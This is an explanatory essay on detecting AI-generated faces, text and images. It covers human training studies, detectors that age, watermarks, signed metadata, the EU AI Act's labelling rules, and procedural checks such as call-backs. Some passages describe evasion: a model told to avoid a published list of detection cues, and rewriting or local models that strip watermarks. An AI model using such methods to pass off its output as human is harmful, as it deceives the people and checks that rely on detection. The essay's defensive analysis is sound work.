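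Some of the Act's other rules should help. A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must have it assessed again, and the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. But changes the provider planned for in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications, and the instructions can cover only weaknesses the provider has found.

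An update like the one in Bansal and colleagues' experiment could therefore mislead an overseer even if the provider reported its accuracy truthfully. An overseer who had trained on the old version would read that accuracy had risen from 80% to 85% and might reasonably check less, just as the AI began to make mistakes in the cases where they had learned to trust it.

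## Can people's beliefs be kept current, or must checks stop relying on them?

An organisation that wants fewer people to be fooled by AI can train them, give them detection software, look for labels that show where a file came from, or adopt checks that work whether a person or an AI made the file. Only training is meant to update people's own judgement. The other three rely less on that judgement, but they can also go out of date.

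### Training people to recognise AI faces

In June 2026, psychologists at the Australian National University reported that a new kind of training made people much better at detecting AI-generated faces (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026, *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*). They tested 45 people before and after training, and the second test used faces that had not appeared in training. Everyone improved, average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best participants were almost perfect. A control study, in which people took the test twice without training, ruled out practice as the explanation.

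*Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) describes training with six blocks of 96 tasks. Participants saw faces labelled as real or AI and rated their symmetry, proportionality, attractiveness, expressiveness, distinctiveness and memorability. Nobody told them how to use these ratings to recognise AI. A generator learns from a huge number of faces and tends towards their average, so its faces are usually more symmetrical, well-proportioned and attractive than real ones, but less expressive, distinctive and memorable.

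Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so if it nearly doubled, participants must have started at about 50% or lower, which is no better than guessing. Dawel says in ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) that untrained people often take symmetry and attractiveness as signs of a real person. Part of the gain may therefore have come from teaching participants that a difference they could already see was a sign of an AI face, not a real one. Someone who remembers the strange faces early generators produced could easily assume that a symmetrical, attractive face is real, but the reports of the study don't say where participants' beliefs came from.

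A Canadian team repeated the training online. MacLaurin reports in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* that accuracy rose by "nearly 30 per cent" in less than an hour and that people answered faster. One of the Canadian researchers said the participants improved just as much as the Australians. That could be true if the 30 per cent means percentage points, but if it means 30% of the starting accuracy, the gain was much smaller.

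All the evidence so far concerns faces from StyleGAN, a family of face generators whose first version dates from 2018. Dawel said her team did not yet know whether the training works on other AI faces, and was trying to make the benefit last. She and her colleagues expect overall impressions to stay useful for longer than visible flaws, because generators' tendency to make average-looking faces comes from how they learn. But users can ask newer generators for a crooked nose and uneven eyes, or make 50 faces and keep the most memorable. A viewer who had learned that distinctive faces are real would then mistake these for real ones.

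In an earlier experiment, Gray and colleagues (2025) taught people to look for common rendering errors in AI-generated faces and told them after each practice face whether they were right (*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*). The training took five minutes and the study had 664 participants, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025). Typical viewers caught 31% of AI faces without training and 51% with it. Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, caught 41% without training and 64% with it.

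Typical viewers still missed about half the AI faces after training. According to Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*, a scientist who reviewed the work objected that the researchers had not tested people again later. So we don't know how long the effects of either kind of training last.

### What feedback teaches readers

In an experiment by Milička and colleagues, feedback made readers about ten percentage points more accurate at telling Czech texts by GPT-4o from human ones. The researchers did not tell readers what to look for, so readers had to find their own cues. The odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each further pair of texts for readers who got feedback, but did not reliably change for those who got none.

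Feedback also changed how readers' confidence related to their accuracy. Each extra point on a seven-point confidence scale was associated with 13% lower odds of being right without feedback and 9% higher odds with it, though the latter association was not statistically significant (p = .086). Feedback therefore stopped confidence from being misleading, but may not have made it a good guide. Even so, a teacher who learns that feeling sure is weak evidence might wrongly accuse fewer students.

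Readers tended to assume that a person had written whichever text they found easier to read. This mistaken belief was weaker in the group that received feedback, but it persisted. The odds of a right answer were 7.8 times as high without feedback, and 3.4 times as high with it, when the human text was the easier one.

Everyone in this experiment judged one model's writing in a single session, so the results can't show whether the skill carries over to the next model. Outside an experiment, people rarely get such feedback. An employer could provide it by testing staff every few months on examples from current systems, but somebody would have to keep making the tests.

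### Why lists of cues expire

A list of flaws is the easiest training to give, but it goes out of date the fastest. Macdonald (2026) points out in *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* that a flaw can disappear with a software update or a different prompt. Nobody tells the people who learned the list when that happens, so they keep using it. They may even be more confident than they were before the training, since Clark and colleagues' practice examples raised readers' confidence much more than their accuracy.

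People can also use a published list of cues to learn what to avoid. When Russell and colleagues gave o1-pro a guidebook of the cues their best readers used and told it to avoid them, one of those readers recognized none of its articles as AI-written.

Trainers can reduce the damage by dating their advice, naming the systems it was based on, and reminding people that the absence of a flaw, such as a sixth finger, proves little. They can also show that AI will write slang, add typos or imitate a phone snapshot when someone asks. That lesson should not go out of date, because better models usually follow such instructions more closely. But people learn from it only which cues to distrust, not how to recognise AI.

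### Giving the job to a machine

AI models overtook young adults at recognising AI-generated portraits within about four weeks in the summer of 2026. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* found that the best of 14 models tested in June only matched adults in their twenties and thirties. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, with real and AI portraits given equal weight. Adults in their twenties averaged 88.5% and adults in their sixties 65.9%. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 AI portraits, but also mislabelled 22.7% of the real ones as AI-generated.

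Suppose a dating site checks 1,000 profile pictures, of which AI made 50. If everyone performed as they did in the study, the results would be:

| Judge | AI pictures caught | Real pictures wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged picture is AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults of all ages | 42 | 136 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50 | 216 | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 14 | 75% |

Fable 5 separated the two kinds of portrait slightly better than Sol did (a d′ of 3.4 against 3.1), but it labelled portraits "AI" so readily that four in five of those labels would be wrong here. When the researchers repeated the test five times with different example pictures, a model also changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits, on average. The portraits dated from July 2025, so the test provides little evidence of how well the models would judge images from generators as new as they are.

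Machine detectors now wrongly flag far fewer human-written texts as AI-generated. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on 36,427 documents, including essays, news and fiction. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI, the same share as the specialised detector Pangram 4.1. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the finding that general models can match its product hardly favours the company.

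This ability is new. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o from 2024 was right about who wrote the prose 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 from 2025 was right 75% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. In May 2026, critics mocked the literary magazine *Granta* for asking Claude whether AI had written a story. Desai and colleagues think *Granta* was only a few months early. The critics' belief that chatbots can't recognise AI text had been correct for older models, but such a belief can become outdated as models improve.

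The models were less accurate on human texts that AI had rewritten or polished. Fable 5.2 classified 81% of these correctly, though some of the edits changed only about 2% of the words. Among news articles published after the models' release that Pangram classified as human, the models flagged 0.5% to 5% as AI-written. Nobody could confirm who wrote these articles, so some of the flags may have been correct.

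Models can also use bad cues. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. On human texts that AI had rewritten, its accuracy was 35% when it used this argument and 80% otherwise. But changing all the years to 2026 in 190 documents hardly changed its verdicts, so it may have used the dates more to justify wrong answers than to reach them.

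Using these models puts reviewers' privacy at risk. Given only the text, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews. A journal that uses such a model to check reviews for AI-written text could also find out who wrote them.

### Detectors age too

Detection software also learns from the systems of its time. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, sorted 67 image generators by release date and measured how often a detector rated an AI image as more suspicious than a real one, where guessing would score 50%. They compared their own method, SaySee, with SimplicityPrevails, the existing detector that did best across all their tests:

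| Generator released | Number of generators | SimplicityPrevails | SaySee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 or earlier | 18 | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| 2023 | 6 | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 2024 | 11 | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| First half of 2025 | 13 | 93.7% | 98.6% |
| Second half of 2025 | 14 | 88.2% | 96.4% |
| 2026 | 5 | 78.8% | 95.0% |

SimplicityPrevails learned from images by Stable Diffusion 1.4, a generator from 2022, and did worse on generators further from that date. SaySee uses a model that already links pictures with words, and learns no cues from AI images. It measures whether an image is closer to descriptions such as "an AI-generated painting" or to descriptions of human work, then uses real pictures to correct for things like file format. Relying on this general idea of an AI image has worked better over time than relying on the traces of a particular generator.

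Even so, when SaySee had to classify images as real or AI-generated, it caught 96.9% of AI images in older standard tests but 76.5% in tests with the latest generators. It wrongly flagged very few real pictures in either. In one collection of text-heavy images from GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, it caught only 17.8%. Xu, Zhou and colleagues attribute that low rate mainly to the text and to how the files were processed, so not every drop in these tests is due to newer generators.

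Some detectors never learned what their developers intended. In one common training set, all the real pictures are JPEG files and all the AI pictures are PNGs. One detector that researchers trained on it learned to recognise the file format, so it caught only 1.2% of AI images saved as JPEGs.

Detectors have also become less reliable on images that people shared as misinformation. In *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), the score of a detector called RINE fell from 74.7% in early 2023 to 39.3% in late 2025. The detectors in that study missed more and more AI images, though they wrongly flagged real photographs about as often as before.

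Developers can update an outdated AI-image detector more easily than teachers can retrain people. Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues found in *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) that even a small number of images from a new generator helped a detector adapt to it. Their full method, which also collects images from fact-checking articles, raised the average accuracy of two detectors by about 9% and 8%. A developer can then send the update to every user. But someone has to obtain the new images first, and until then users may trust a detector that no longer works well.

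### How signed metadata and watermarks work

Provenance tools record where a file came from, so people don't have to guess from how it looks or sounds. With signed metadata, a camera or program attaches a record of how it made the file, computes a short fingerprint of the contents, and signs the record and fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the contents or the record have changed since.

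The record is easy to lose, because a screenshot creates a new file without it and many websites strip such data from uploads. Its absence therefore proves nothing. Even a valid record proves only what the signer recorded, since a camera can photograph a fake picture on a screen and correctly sign the result as a genuine photograph.

A watermark is part of the content itself. For images, software changes the pixels in a pattern too faint to see. One common method for text uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into favoured and other words before the model picks each word. The model then chooses favoured words slightly more often. Someone with the key can count them and calculate:

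z = (favoured words − γ × all words) ÷ √(all words × γ × (1 − γ))

Here γ is the share of the vocabulary that is favoured, and z measures how far the count of favoured words is above what chance would produce. If γ is a half and 130 of 200 words are favoured, z is about 4.2, and fewer than one human text in 50,000 would score as high by chance. Short messages are hard to check because the same share of favoured words is weaker evidence in them. A 20-word message with 13 favoured words has a z of 1.3, which about one human message in eight would match.

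Rewriting also weakens the watermark. If someone replaces half the words in the 200-word text, the expected number of favoured words falls to about 115 or lower, and about one in 50 human texts would contain at least 115. People who run a downloadable model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

Neither tool depends on AI making mistakes, so neither automatically stops working as models improve. Their main weakness is that they only identify files from people who use cooperating products and don't try to remove the marks.

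### What Article 50 requires

In the European Union, some of this is now compulsory. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as Kovalchuk (2026) explains in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*. Its main duties are:

- Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with AI.
- Providers of systems that generate or manipulate content must mark the output in a form that machines can read.
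- Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest.

According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), providers had extra time, until 2 December, to add machine-readable marks to systems already on the market before August. A provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

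Companies have started to adapt. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* reports that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark Claude's text (Uuk, 2026). Some people claimed that watermarking makes AI writing worse, but experts rejected the claim.

The Act leaves a lot of AI output without a visible label. Its exceptions include systems that only help with standard editing and public-interest text that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for. People who use AI privately don't count as deployers, so someone who sends a friend an apology written by a chatbot doesn't have to disclose that. The chatbot's provider may have to mark the text, but the friend would need to run a check to find the mark.

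### Does a missing label mean a person made it?

AI labels could create a new outdated belief, that anything without a label is human work. Psychologists have found that putting warnings on some false headlines can make people more willing to believe headlines without one, which they call the implied truth effect. AI labels could plausibly do the same, but the effect may differ because fact-check warnings concern whether a story is true, while AI labels concern who or what made it.

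People would often be right to draw that conclusion about who made something and still be wrong to feel safer. Suppose 240 of 1,000 images come from AI, and 40 of those are meant to deceive. Then labels arrive. They cover 180 of the 200 harmless AI images and none of the deceptive ones, because fraudsters remove them:

| | Before labels | Unlabelled images after labels |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 1,000 | 820 |
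| AI images | 240 (24%) | 60 (7%) |
| Deceptive AI images | 40 (4%) | 40 (5%) |

An unlabelled image is now much more likely to be real. But the risk that it is a deceptive fake has risen slightly, because the labels removed only harmless fakes from the unlabelled group. A viewer who stops checking unlabelled images would be worse off than before.

### Checks that work whoever or whatever made it

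Some procedures don't require anyone to judge whether AI was involved. For example, when a manager seems to request a payment, the employee can call the manager back on a number from the company's own records. A fraudster who has copied the manager's face and voice still doesn't have the manager's phone. The check also stops human impersonators, and better voice generators don't weaken it. It can fail if the fraudster has taken over the phone number or someone inside the company is involved.

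Call-backs cost little compared with a large loss. If a company makes 2,000 large payments a year and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take about 333 hours, which costs $20,000 at $60 an hour. If the calls would always stop a fraud like the $25 million one at Arup, they are worth making as long as the yearly chance of such a fraud is above one in 1,250. But they delay urgent payments, and they only work if employees feel able to question a senior manager.

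Supervised exams show what students can do without AI, provided nobody smuggles in a device, so markers don't have to recognise AI's writing style. But they cost more than take-home essays and exclude more people. Students who are ill, live far away, care for relatives or rely on their own equipment may find them harder to attend. Universities can make special arrangements, but these add to the cost. A timed exam also can't test whether someone can research and revise a long essay. Oral exams can test whether students understand their essays, but 15 minutes each for 300 students takes 75 hours.

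Other checks test the content. An editor can check that the town in a freelancer's story exists, and a programmer can try to reproduce a reported bug. These tests also catch human lies and mistakes, and they don't reject good work because AI helped with it. But they take more work as the amount of material grows, as curl's maintainers found.

Some procedures still rely on beliefs about AI, as the failures of voiceprints and survey attention checks show. Calling a known number tests for something only the right person should have, and fact-checking tests whether a statement is true, so improvements in AI imitation weaken these checks less.

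Neither approach works well when a text's value depends on who wrote it, as with a survey answer, an apology or a forum member's account of their own life. No one can look up whether an opinion is sincere. A website can ask for proof of identity, but that shuts out people without documents and people who will only speak anonymously. It also shows only that a real person holds the account, and that person can still paste in a chatbot's answer.
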